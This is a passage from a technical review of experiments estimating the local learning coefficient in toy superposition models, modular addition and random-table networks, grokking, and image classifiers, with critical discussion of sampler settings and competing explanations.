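| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The free energies of the 5-gon and 6-gon are equal when 0.02055n = 1.5 log n, which happens at n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues used a standard normal prior, which adds half the squared length of the parameter vector to the free energy, or 3.62 for the 5-gon and 6.38 for the 6-gon. Including these terms moves the crossover to n = 601. Using the LLC estimates in place of the exact values gives about 539. The two estimates are too high by similar amounts, and only their difference affects the crossover.

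To test the prediction, they sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method for small models. For each value of n, they generated ten data sets and ran six chains on each, keeping 3,000 samples per data set. They classified each sample by the number of corners in its polygon and the number of positive biases, and inspected clusters of samples to check the labels. The most common polygon changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 data points. With five features, the same procedure showed the expected change from the 4-gon to the 5-gon.

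The match is good evidence that the exact LLCs matter for the posterior, but it covers only a limited range of n. Below about 400 data points, many samples were far from any known polygon, and at 4,000 the chains got stuck near their starting points. *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, an explainer on the study, warns against taking the figure of 601 too literally, because the free-energy formula is exact only as n goes to infinity.

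Chen and colleagues define the likelihood with a factor of ½ in front of the squared error but leave it out of their crossover calculation. Including it would move the predicted crossover to about 1,300, well outside the range where the change occurred. The prediction therefore matches the result only if the sampler also left out the ½.

### Opposing staircases during training

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with ordinary SGD for 4,500 epochs, using 1,000 training examples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started each run from a 4-gon with a little noise added, so that it would pass through high-loss polygons early. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 epochs.

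The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. The level stretches matched the losses of known polygons. Only a minority of the 30 random seeds in the first experiment produced a jump between polygons, but in those that did, the LLC estimate rose each time the loss fell. Plotted together, the two curves look like opposing staircases. Chen and colleagues observed these sequences:

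- 4++−−− → 4+−− → 4−
- 4+−−− → 4−−
- 4++−− → 4+− → 4
- 4++− → 4+ → 5 → 5+

In the first two jumps of the last sequence, for example, the loss falls from 0.153 to 0.104 and then to 0.069, while the table's estimates for the same polygons rise from 4.1 to 5.8 and then to 7.7. In every jump except 5 → 5+, the network starts to represent one more feature and has one fewer positive bias, so the rise in the estimate accompanies a visible change in what the network stores. Small transformers also learn in steps, but the estimate falls during grokking, which is also a late improvement.

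Chen and colleagues could not tune the sampler for each polygon because they did not know in advance which polygons a run would reach. They estimated the LLC every 30 epochs with 500 sampling steps on the full training set, a step size of 0.001 and γ = 1. That step size is between 20 and 2,000 times larger than those in the table, and it gave negative estimates at the most degenerate polygons. The estimated value at each plateau therefore means little, but whether the estimate rises or falls between plateaus is more reliable.

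### Whether the free energy explains the jumps

The same polygons appear in the posterior and in SGD training. Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis to link the two. Under this hypothesis, whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior's ranking of the two solutions swaps in the same direction at some number of data points. They state that such a relation need not hold in general.

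If the slower-growing terms are ignored, the crossover required by the hypothesis exists whenever the loss falls and the LLC rises. Training tends to lower the loss anyway, so the main test is whether the LLC rises. An exact calculation shows that it does for the 5-gon and 5+-gon. For 4+−−− → 4−−, the estimates go from 1.62 to 1.69 with standard deviations of almost 0.9, which is no evidence of a rise. Chen and colleagues call both this jump and 4++−−− → 4+−− inconclusive.

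Uncertainty in the LLCs also makes the calculated crossovers uncertain. For 4+ → 5, Chen and colleagues assumed that the LLC rises by 2 and calculated a crossover at about 380 data points. Using the 5-gon's exact value of 7 and the 4+-gon's estimate of 5.76, the rise is 1.24 and the crossover is at about 237 data points.

For the jumps in a run to occur in the same order as the posterior's crossovers, each jump must also lower the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. The sequence from 4++− to 5+ meets this condition, but the first two jumps are almost tied. Using exact LLCs where they exist, the decreases in loss per unit of added LLC are 0.0292, 0.0286 and 0.0046.

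The free energy at the actual size of the training set does not predict what SGD did. With 1,000 data points, the 6-gon has a much lower free energy than the 5-gon, yet Chen and colleagues never saw training jump from one to the other. Training did go from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon, even though the formula gives the 5-gon the lower free energy until about 1,590 data points. (This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which requires a crossover only at some sample size.)

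The loss formula suggests a simpler reason for the missing jump to the 6-gon. Near the 5-gon, the sixth feature's weights and bias do not affect the loss, so their gradient is zero. If a run settles well inside this flat region, the gradient cannot bring the sixth feature into use, even if the 6-gon has much lower free energy. *Growth and Form* says that these experiments do not falsify the hypothesis and that it remains unclear what the Bayesian theory implies about jumps during SGD.

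Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models for 4,500 iterations and estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints in each, using 400 sampling steps with a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and γ = 1. A drop in the smoothed training loss counted as a transition if it was at least 10 per cent of the total decrease. The fitted line between free-energy change and log time sloped upwards with this definition and downwards with a cruder one without smoothing. Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive.

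### Less sparse inputs and larger models

Neubauer and Assis report in *Toy Models of Superposition 2* that they reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues before extending them to less sparse inputs. Their features are on or off, and several can be on at once. They ran 4,000 trainings, with 200 seeds for each combination of ten sparsity levels and two starting points, a noisy 4-gon and the best hexagon for sparse inputs. With on-off features, that hexagon has vectors of length √2 and biases of −1, so it reconstructs any single active feature perfectly.

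Runs again clustered at distinct loss levels, and solutions with lower loss generally had higher LLC estimates. However, the shape of the best solution changed with sparsity. Hexagons were best only for the sparsest inputs, at sparsity 0.964 and above. At 0.938 the best solution was a pentagon with one axis of symmetry, and at 0.811 various 4-gons were best. So the link between lower loss and higher LLC estimates isn't limited to the regular polygons that Chen and colleagues classified. Neubauer and Assis warn that the absolute estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings, and advise comparing them only within one sparsity level.

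The polygons occur in very small models. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy models with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow models represented only some of the features, and the number represented grew continuously with width until the models represented all of them. This change occurs across models of different widths, so it does not correspond to the sudden jumps within one training run, and it does not show whether large toy models have the same staircases.

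## Modular addition and random tables: generalizing and memorizing networks compared

A network can reach the same low training loss by learning a rule or by memorizing its examples one by one, so researchers have asked whether the LLC distinguishes the two solutions. A clean comparison needs two tasks of the same size and format, one with a rule and one without, such as a modular addition table and a table of random entries.

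Addition modulo p works like addition on a dial with p positions, numbered from 0 to p − 1. On a dial with 12 positions, 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives two numbers and outputs one of p possible answers. The addition table has p² entries, and the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest.

Modular addition is useful because researchers know what the network learns. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer. The network places the numbers around a circle, with the number a at an angle of 360ka/p degrees for some whole number k. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo p, because full turns don't change an angle. The network then scores each candidate answer by how close its angle is to the result. Each value of k gives a separate working version of the algorithm, called a circuit, and a network often learns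 several.

For the task without a rule, the experimenter fills a table of the same size with random answers. The tables in the main study were commutative, so a and b gave the same answer in either order. Apart from this symmetry, a network can only memorize the answers.

### Linear and quadratic growth

The main measurements come from a two-day hackathon in October 2023, where Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob trained small networks on both tasks and estimated their LLCs with code published as *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*. They reported the results on a forum as early work.

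Their networks turn each input number into a short vector, pass the two vectors through a hidden layer and give each possible answer a score. They report network sizes of about 500 to 8,000 "neurons", which probably means parameters, since the example in their code has only 48 hidden units. For addition, they used primes from 23 to 53 and averaged five runs for each prime. For random tables, where p doesn't have to be prime, they used multiples of 5 up to 40. The training set contained 80 per cent of the table.

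The example sampler settings in the code are 3,000 SGLD steps, a step size of 0.001, batches of 64 and a localization strength of γ = 5. These are for checkpoints of a network trained at p = 53, and the settings for the fully trained networks may have differed.

For networks that had learned addition, the estimate grew almost exactly in proportion to p, with a slope close to 8. For networks that had memorized random tables, it grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 it differed from the number of training entries, 0.8p², by a nearly constant amount.

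The table shows how quickly these two laws separate. It gives values of the formulas, not individual measurements, and ignores the offset.

| p | Prediction for one addition circuit (4p) | Line fitted to addition networks (8p) | Entries memorized from a random table (0.8p²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 40 | 160 | 320 | 1,280 |

The two fitted formulas give equal estimates at p = 10. For larger p, the fitted estimate for memorizing a table is p/10 times the one for learning to add. For smaller p, the formulas imply that memorization is the simpler solution, although Panickssery and Vaintrob trained no addition networks that small. At sizes where both kinds of network were trained, the memorizing networks had clearly higher estimates than addition networks with the same architecture.

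The largest architecture had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its estimated local learning coefficients were only slightly higher. At p = 53, networks had between four and seven circuits, but their estimates were all within about 10 per cent of each other. If each circuit added the same amount, a network with seven would have an estimate 75 per cent higher than a network with four.

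### The unexplained slope

Panickssery and Vaintrob expected the slope for addition to be 4 because they put the minimum number of effective dimensions for a working network at 4p. A simple count also gives 4p, since one circuit places p input numbers and p possible answers at points in a plane, and each of these 2p points needs two coordinates.

The measured slope was twice the predicted slope, but the actual discrepancy may be a factor of four. The paper writes the volume law as ε^(d/2) and calls d the learning coefficient, so its coefficient is twice the LLC as Watanabe defines it, and a dimension of 4p corresponds to an LLC of 2p. Watanabe's estimator returns the LLC itself, so the measured slope is four times the prediction unless the paper doubled the estimator's output before plotting it. The choice of definition does not affect whether the growth is linear or quadratic.

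They suggested after seeing the result that a good solution might need at least two circuits. They also described an idealized loss to explain why the total number of circuits seemed to make little difference. Suppose a network has c circuits and performs perfectly as long as any k of them work. Let Cᵢ be the set of parameter settings where circuit i works. Their idealized loss is

f(w) = Σ ∏ dist(w, Cᵢ)²,

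where dist is the distance from w to Cᵢ. The sum runs over every group of c − k + 1 circuits, and each product runs over the circuits in one group. If k circuits work, every group contains at least one of them, so every product is zero.

With k = 1, the loss is a single product of all the squared distances. Its LLC is the same for any number of circuits as for one, just as w₁²w₂² has the same LLC as w₁² alone. This would explain why extra circuits don't raise the estimate, but it predicts the slope for one circuit.

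The idealized loss can explain the weak dependence on the number of circuits, but not the doubled slope, even with k = 2. If the circuits impose equal numbers of independent conditions on the parameters, the LLC at a point where all c circuits work is c/(c − k + 1) times the value for one circuit. For k = 2, this factor is 4/3 with four circuits and 7/6 with seven. It reaches 2 only with exactly two circuits, and every network in the study had at least four.

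Real networks also depart from the idealized loss. Panickssery and Vaintrob noted that several circuits together achieve a much lower loss than the idealized one implies. They expected the number of circuits to matter more under a strong weight penalty, which keeps each circuit small. Under a weak penalty, they expected the estimate to become degenerate.

### How much weight the scaling laws can bear

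Unlike the tests on deep linear networks, this study had no exact LLC to compare with. The predictions come from counting dimensions. (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, have since derived exact formulas for a related network whose hidden units square their inputs.)

The count for random tables is especially uncertain because the tables are commutative. At p = 25, the training set has 500 entries, but if they are chosen at random, they cover only about 308 unordered pairs of numbers. A network that used the symmetry could store about 308 answers instead of 500. The close match with 0.8p² suggests that the networks stored the two orders separately, unless the match is partly a coincidence. There is also no theorem that each memorized answer should add exactly one to the estimate.

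The quadratic fit got worse above p = 25, where the networks no longer reached a loss near zero. Panickssery and Vaintrob believe that the fit would hold to higher p in larger networks. At a fixed width it must eventually fail, because the LLC can't exceed half the number of parameters, which grows only linearly with p.

The addition results also cover a narrow range of primes. The networks could learn addition modulo much larger primes, but above 50 they finished training with a higher loss and gave noisier estimates. Panickssery and Vaintrob conjecture that longer training with a smaller learning rate would preserve the straight line.

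A more basic mismatch is that the theory concerns independent samples whose number grows without limit, while a modular addition table has only p² entries (2,809 at p = 53), and a larger table is a different task. The answers are also certain, so the cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the network's scores grow without bound, and no finite parameter setting is an exact minimum. A weight penalty during training can stop this growth, but the network is then at a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, and the sampler settings in the example omit the penalty.

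The estimate also depends on p through the sampler's pull towards the trained parameters. With β = 1/log n and γ = 5, a direction contributes half its full amount when its curvature is about 0.27 at p = 10, 0.06 at p = 25 and 0.02 at p = 53. If these settings were the same for all table sizes, the measured growth reflects changes in curvature as well as in the number of directions that matter.

Lakkapragada later measured scaling in two families of models where the right answer is known, and the results show that such a curve can be misleading. The first family was linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of width r. When the target has rank r, their exact LLC is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is about 13 per cent too low.

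The second family consisted of polynomials of degree up to 1,000, each fitted to 500 points. These are ordinary models, so the LLC should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates fell below that, and fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval around zero. Lakkapragada attributed this to different polynomials giving the same function on a short interval, but two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. A likelier reason is that high powers of a number below one are tiny. Their coefficients barely affect the loss, so the pull hides them from the sampler. (Above degree 499, the 500 points also can't determine all the coefficients.)

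These caveats don't remove the contrast between modular addition and random tables, but they make the exact slopes less believable than the linear and quadratic shapes. Comparing the two tasks at a single table size is safer than relying on either the slopes or the shapes.

The comparison also requires both networks to have the same architecture. Lakkapragada described a side experiment, only in a footnote, in which a wide ReLU network memorized a sine-wave regression task, while a linear model built from sine and cosine functions learned it compactly. The memorizing network had the lower LLC estimate because it was much more degenerate. This result is similar to Lau and colleagues' contrived model in which a random table has a lower LLC than a plain function.

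### Memorizing a few tasks or many

A later experiment varied how much a network had to memorize. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 examples. Each example had eight input numbers and an output, which was their weighted sum plus noise. The weights, called a task, stayed the same within a sequence, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it.

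Carroll and colleagues drew the tasks from a fixed set of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a model on an unlimited supply. A transformer can do well by memorizing the M tasks and working out which one fits the current sequence. It can also use ridge regression, which estimates the weights for each sequence and so works for new tasks. When M is finite, memorizing always has the lower expected loss, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

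At the end of training, models with up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorizing method, and those with at least 362 behaved like ridge regression. The models with 182 and 256 tasks fell in between.

The LLC estimate for the memorizing models rose with the number of tasks, M. It was below the estimate for ridge regression when M was very small and crossed it at an M of roughly 6 to 16, about where models began to pass through a ridge-like phase during training. By this measure, memorizing a handful of tasks was therefore simpler than learning the general method. The modular arithmetic formulas likewise imply that memorizing is simpler for tables smaller than p = 10. A low estimate therefore does not show that a network generalizes unless one also knows how much there is to memorize.

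The estimate stopped rising above M = 32 tasks, even though models trained on 64 and 128 tasks still behaved like memorizers. This doesn't fit a constant increase in the estimate per memorized task. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may only have approximated the memorizing method. Changing M also changes the training data, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the amount memorized.

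They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500, with a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. They used the same settings for every model to keep the comparison fair. Some chains for fully trained models with few tasks had not levelled off, which probably makes those estimates too low and exaggerates the rise with M. The remaining drift was under 2 per cent at 22 of the 25 checkpoints they examined.

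### Memorized examples within one network

The estimator can also show which training examples a network has memorized. During sampling, the program records the loss on each example and multiplies its average rise by nβ. The mean of these values over the training set is the ordinary LLC estimate, so an example with a high value contributes more than average to that estimate.

The forum post *Interpreting Complexity* describes training a small classifier with 256 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, 10 per cent of which had deliberately wrong labels. The trained network reproduced almost all the wrong labels and still classified new images almost perfectly, so it had learned the general task and memorized the exceptions.

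The mislabeled images had clearly higher values than the normal ones. A linear classifier that used each image's losses over 1,000 sampling steps could also identify them, with an accuracy above 95 per cent. However, if a tenth of the images were mislabeled, calling every image normal would be 90 per cent accurate. The classifier's precision is more informative. Of the images it flagged, 96 per cent were mislabeled.

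In a second network trained on correctly labelled digits, the highest values belonged mostly to misshapen or ambiguous images. The values did not correlate with the images' loss before sampling, so they don't simply rank the images by the network's error. Neither experiment compared the total LLC of networks trained with different shares of wrong labels, so the results don't show how much each memorized image adds to the LLC.

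The values also depended on the inverse temperature, β. *Interpreting Complexity* includes a two-layer transformer trained on both modular addition and modular multiplication. Some addition problems had high values at low β, but these fell quickly as β rose. A high value for one example can therefore reflect the sampler's settings as well as how the network handles that example.

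## Grokking: how the estimate moves when generalization arrives late

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks that learned small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. A network learning modular addition first memorizes its training examples and gets most other sums wrong, then later learns to solve those too. The training loss is low both before and after the jump, so it barely shows the change.

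Singular learning theory suggests that the LLC should reflect grokking. In the free-energy formula, nL + λ log n, two solutions that fit the training data equally well differ only in λ, the LLC, so a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower value. Watanabe also proved that such a learner's expected excess error on new data is about λ/n. Networks that memorize random tables have higher estimates than networks that learn to add, so if training moves from a memorizing solution to a general one, the estimate should fall while the training loss stays nearly level. The estimator uses only training data, so this fall should be detectable without a test set.

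This prediction does not strictly fit the definition of the LLC, which uses the population loss. Here that is the loss over the whole addition table, and a network that has only memorized the training examples is far from a minimum of it. The experiments therefore measure degeneracy relative to the training examples, as if those were the whole population.

### Runs with 25 checkpoints

Panickssery and Vaintrob tried tracking the estimate through grokking at their 2023 hackathon. Their example code trains a network on addition modulo 53 for 1,500 batches, saves 25 checkpoints, and runs the sampler on each with one extra restriction.

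Partway through training, an ordinary chain would move downhill to parameters with lower loss and return too low an estimate. To limit this, Panickssery and Vaintrob computed the gradient once, at the checkpoint, and restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to it. The loss has zero slope in those directions at the checkpoint, but it may still curve downwards. The restriction also becomes less effective as the chain moves away, because the gradient points in a different direction elsewhere.

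The forum post *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports that the estimates closely followed performance on the held-out sums and reflected the change from memorizing to generalizing. The curves looked similar across runs with the same sampler settings. The post also calls the method an ad hoc extension to points where the LLC has no exact value, and warns that it is more sensitive to the settings there than at a minimum.

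A reader's comment under the post disputes the main result. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the reader could not see in the LLC curve where generalization began. The estimate only began to climb faster, which the falling training loss might explain. Under the prediction, the estimate should fall at that point.

These settings are also poorly suited to studying grokking. The example trains on 95 per cent of the table, leaving only about 140 sums for testing, and Panickssery and Vaintrob note that their networks generalize early. There is hardly a long period of level training loss in which to look for a fall in the estimate.

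### A hundred runs with squared units

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) shows a much clearer fall in the estimate. It is a version of the study whose exact formulas came up in the last section. Each hidden unit in its network has one weight for every possible first number and one for every possible second number. The unit adds the two weights that match the input, squares the sum, and passes the result to the p possible answers through p output weights. Squaring the sum produces a product of the two weights, which the network needs to combine two angles into one.

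The main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. Cullen and colleagues trained the networks with squared error, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 128 and a weight penalty of 0.00001. In the baseline setup, they trained on 40 per cent of the table for 100,000 epochs. For each estimate, they ran three chains with a step size of 0.0001, γ = 5 and nβ = 30, discarded 100 steps and kept 600.

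Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The LLC estimate peaked before the networks generalized. It then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply, and kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, until it reached a plateau. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a complex memorizing region to a simpler generalizing one. They saw similar curves when they varied p, the width, the learning rate or the weight penalty.

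The published curves are averages over seeds. If some networks generalize earlier than others, averaging can blur the order of events within a run, so the early peak is weaker evidence about any single network than it looks.

They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter, estimating it from 100 random directions at each point. The trace and the LLC estimate stayed close together until the end of the grokking phase, and both peaked before generalization, so the LLC estimate was no earlier a sign of generalization than this much older measure of curvature. After the grokking phase, the trace began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling.

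The sampler settings may account for part of the match. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the sampler's pull reduces the contribution of a direction with curvature h to about 3h when h is well below 1/6. If most directions are that shallow, the estimate is roughly three times the trace. The chains ran for only 700 steps, and the pull takes about 4,000 to reach full effect. This lowers the contribution of shallow directions but keeps it proportional to curvature. A steep direction can contribute at most 1/2. If the remaining directions sharpen after generalization, as Cullen and colleagues suggest, the trace can therefore rise without raising the estimate.

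### What the exact formulas predict

To model memorization, Cullen and colleagues freeze the input weights at their random starting values and let only the output weights fit the data. The LLC is then p/2 times the number of linearly independent activity patterns that the K hidden units produce over the table. For widths above 2p − 1 but far below p², they give the bounds

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2.

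The upper bound is the exact value for this model, because K random squared units produce K independent patterns when K is at most p².

For the late stage, when the input weights have also learned, the formula is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Each unit has 3p weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a nonzero number and dividing its output weights by the square of that number leaves the network's function unchanged, so one direction per unit adds nothing to the LLC. At a generic solution, meaning one with no special relations between the units, each of the other 3p − 1 directions changes the function and adds 1/2 to the LLC.

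With p = 53 and K = 64, the network has 3 × 53 × 64 = 10,176 parameters, so a nondegenerate model of that size would have an LLC of half that number, 5,088. The formula gives 64 × 158/2 = 5,056, only 32 lower, so a generic solution is hardly degenerate. The table also includes the width used in the main experiment.

| Quantity, for p = 53 | K = 64 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 3pK | 10,176 | 162,816 |
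| Half the parameters | 5,088 | 81,408 |
| Memorizing, input weights frozen, pK/2 | 1,696 | 27,136 |
| Late stage, generic, K(3p − 1)/2 | 5,056 | 80,896 |

The late formula gives a slightly high value for modular addition. Each unit adds one weight from each number, so raising all its first-number weights and lowering all its second-number weights by the same amount also leaves the network's output unchanged. Accounting for this lowers the value at K = 64 to 5,024. The error is larger at K = 1,024, where the formula assumes 161,792 independent directions but the network has only 53³ = 148,877 outputs over the entire table.

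The two formulas predict that the LLC triples when the network generalizes, but they count different parameters. The memorizing formula covers only the output weights, a third of the total, whereas the sampler moves every weight. A network that has memorized with nearly random input weights is a good candidate for a generic solution, so the generic value probably suits it better. If so, a large fall in the LLC has to come from a generalizing solution that is not generic.

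Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value and say that a trained network's value may be lower. If only some of the units are distinct and active, their number replaces K in the formula. With 16 such units out of 64, for example, the value drops from 5,056 to 1,264.

Units can also overlap without being copies of each other. Suppose that the weights of every unit follow a wave of a single frequency, as in the circular algorithm that transformers learn for this task. The weights of all units with the same frequency then come from the same few patterns. The network's function can change to first order in at most 26p directions per frequency, however many units share it. With five frequencies and p = 53, that is at most 6,890 directions, compared with the generic 161,792. The remaining directions may still add to the LLC, since the loss can rise along them more slowly than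 quadratically, but this kind of solution could produce a large fall in the LLC.

The measurements of fully trained networks don't fit that account well. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate grew linearly with p at several widths, and with K at several values of p. They conclude that a wide network is not simply a small solution plus redundant units, since the LLC would then be about the same at every width. But if the final solutions are generic, the formulas don't explain why the estimate fell during training.

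Straight lines are also a weak test of the late formula, because half the parameter count (3pK/2) and the memorizing value (pK/2) are linear in both p and K too. Only the slopes could distinguish these formulas, and the slopes depend on the absolute values of the estimates, which Cullen and colleagues do not rely on. When they changed γ and the sampler's step size on a single trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. The hackathon estimates barely rose with network size, so the estimate does not always grow in proportion to width in networks that have learned to add.

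### Learning rate and the length of the delay

Cullen and colleagues also asked whether the LLC could explain why some training settings produce more severe grokking than others. They defined severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. A network that fits its training data immediately but has near-zero validation accuracy for half the run scores about 0.5. Runs that end with validation accuracy below 95 per cent score zero.

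Cullen and colleagues found that grokking severity fell markedly as the learning rate rose, under several weight penalties. The LLC also peaked lower during training at larger learning rates. They suggest that large steps steer training away from complex low-loss regions, so the network spends less time memorizing, but they don't claim to have derived this from the theory.

Training speed alone could explain the first trend. A network with a larger learning rate moves further in each epoch, and the severity score averages over a fixed number of epochs, so a network that followed exactly the same path twice as fast would have about half the score. Speed does not explain the lower peak, but a correlation across learning rates can't show that the lower peak shortened the delay. Because failed runs score zero, a learning rate too high for the network to generalize would also look as good as one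 that removed the delay.

### A count of features beside the LLC

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compared the LLC with a measure of how many features a network stores. They trained a network similar to the hackathon one, with 48 hidden units, on addition modulo 53, but used only 40 per cent of the addition table. They trained it for 25,000 steps with a weight penalty of 0.0002 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps.

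To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the hidden activity as a combination of a few entries from a larger dictionary. They took each entry's share of the total activity, computed the entropy of these shares, and used its exponential as the effective number of features. Ten entries with equal shares count as ten features, while three entries with shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent count as 2.8. They divided this number by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

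The LLC estimate rose early in training and then declined smoothly, while the feature count, and with it the measured superposition, dropped sharply just as the network generalized. Across checkpoints, the two measures had a correlation of 0.908 (p < 0.001). Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network first stored individual sums in many overlapping features and then replaced them with a compact rule.

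That correlation comes from one network with one random seed. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the 100 checkpoints are far from 100 independent observations, and the p-value overstates the certainty of the result. Any two quantities that are high early in training and low at the end will correlate strongly. The difference in shape is more informative, because the feature count marks the moment of generalization, which would be hard to identify from the LLC curve alone.

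The sampler's pull toward the trained weights was very strong relative to the loss. Bereska and colleagues used two chains of 500 samples with a step size of 0.003, γ = 5 and nβ = 2, chosen from a grid. The theoretical choice, β = 1/log n, would make nβ about 160 for this training set. At nβ = 2, a direction needs a curvature of 2.5 to contribute half its full amount, and one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes about 4 per cent. The smooth decline in the estimate may therefore reflect a flatter loss surface as much as a drop in the number of directions that matter.

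### Order of events and rival explanations

In both studies that trained on 40 per cent of the table, the estimate began to fall before generalization was complete. In Cullen and colleagues' averages, most of the improvement in accuracy came while the estimate was falling, and the estimate kept falling after accuracy stopped improving. In Bereska and colleagues' run, the estimate was already falling when the feature count dropped. The hackathon runs don't clearly show a fall.

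The fall in the estimate is well supported across random seeds but not across tasks, since all these trajectories come from modular addition, mostly modulo 53. All three groups also used γ = 5 in the settings they describe. Cullen and colleagues cite DeMoss and colleagues (2025), who found that another measure of complexity rises during memorization and collapses at generalization. This makes it less likely that the rise and fall come only from the sampler.

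A falling weight norm (the overall size of the weights) could produce the same curve. Ziming Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that constraining the norm can bring on or suppress grokking. With γ fixed, the estimate depends on how a unit divides its scale between input and output weights, although the true LLC does not. In Cullen and colleagues' network, for example, doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves its output unchanged but makes the loss sixteen times more curved along the output weights. A weight penalty that slowly rebalances and shrinks the weights could therefore lower the estimate even if the network learns no new rule.

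Cullen and colleagues found the rise and fall at several strengths of the weight penalty, but this does not separate the two explanations, because every penalty pushes the norm the same way. Panickssery and Vaintrob observed grokking with no weight penalty, so grokking does not require one. They report training settings for that case but no LLC curve. LLC estimates from runs that hold the norm fixed while test accuracy rises would be a much better test.

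The estimate may also fall because the training loss can keep falling after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent. With cross-entropy, each example contributes less curvature as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. Going from a probability of 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces that curvature about a hundredfold. The sampler's pull toward the trained weights then outweighs the loss in more directions, which lowers the estimate even if the network still only memorizes. Cullen and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem because the curvature of squared error in the network's outputs stays the same as the fit improves.

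### Which solution is preferred and when training reaches it

The free-energy ranking of solutions does not depend on training time. With 1,124 training examples, 40 per cent of the table, log n is about 7, so an LLC lower by 100 outweighs an average training loss higher by up to about 0.62 at every step of training. If the general solution has the lower free energy, it has it throughout the long period in which the network only memorizes, so the free-energy argument does not explain the delay.

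Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis describes which solution Bayesian learning selects, not the dynamics of SGD, and that a complete theory connecting the two is still missing. To link them informally, they rely on earlier work that treats SGD as a sampler whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. That approximation requires gradient noise that varies little across parameter space. But once a network fits every training example closely, the gradient on each example is small and most of the noise disappears. The approximation is therefore least reliable in the period when the network is supposed to drift towards a lower LLC.

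Lakkapragada, whose test of free energy against transition time was inconclusive in toy models of superposition, also ran it on 500 networks with the hackathon architecture, trained on 40 per cent of the table modulo 53. Only 168 of them grokked. For these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition, using 500 sampling steps with γ = 5. The line fitted to free-energy change and log time had the downward slope that Lakkapragada expected, but it explained little of the variation between networks. (The paper's sign conventions conflict, so even the direction of the slope is hard to interpret.)

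The hypothesis borrows from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the speed of a reaction depends on temperature and on the height of the energy barrier that molecules must cross, not on how much lower their energy is on the other side. LLC estimates at the two ends of a transition give no information about a barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists finding a way to measure such barriers as future work.

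## Image classifiers: the effect of optimizer, learning rate, batch size and weight penalty

Two networks that fit the same training data equally well can reach different solutions, depending on how they were trained. In modular addition, larger learning rates gave a lower peak in the LLC estimate. Lau and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments on an image classifier, changing one training choice at a time.

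Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They wanted to test a common idea about implicit regularization, that some training choices steer a network towards simpler solutions even though nothing in the loss rewards simplicity. Researchers believe this happens with a high learning rate (longer training steps), a small batch size (fewer examples per step, which makes the steps noisier) and high momentum (more of the previous steps carried into the next). Lau and colleagues also tested an explicit regularizer, the L2 penalty, which adds α times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss.

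| Choice varied | Values | Learning rate | Batch size | Momentum | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | varied | 512 | 0, repeated at 0.9 | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 0.01 | varied | 0, repeated at 0.9 | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | 0.05 | 512 | varied | 20,000 |
| L2 penalty (α) | 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | 0.0005 | 512 | 0.9 | 15,000 |
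| L2 penalty (α) | 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | 0.001 | 512 | 0 | 50,000 |

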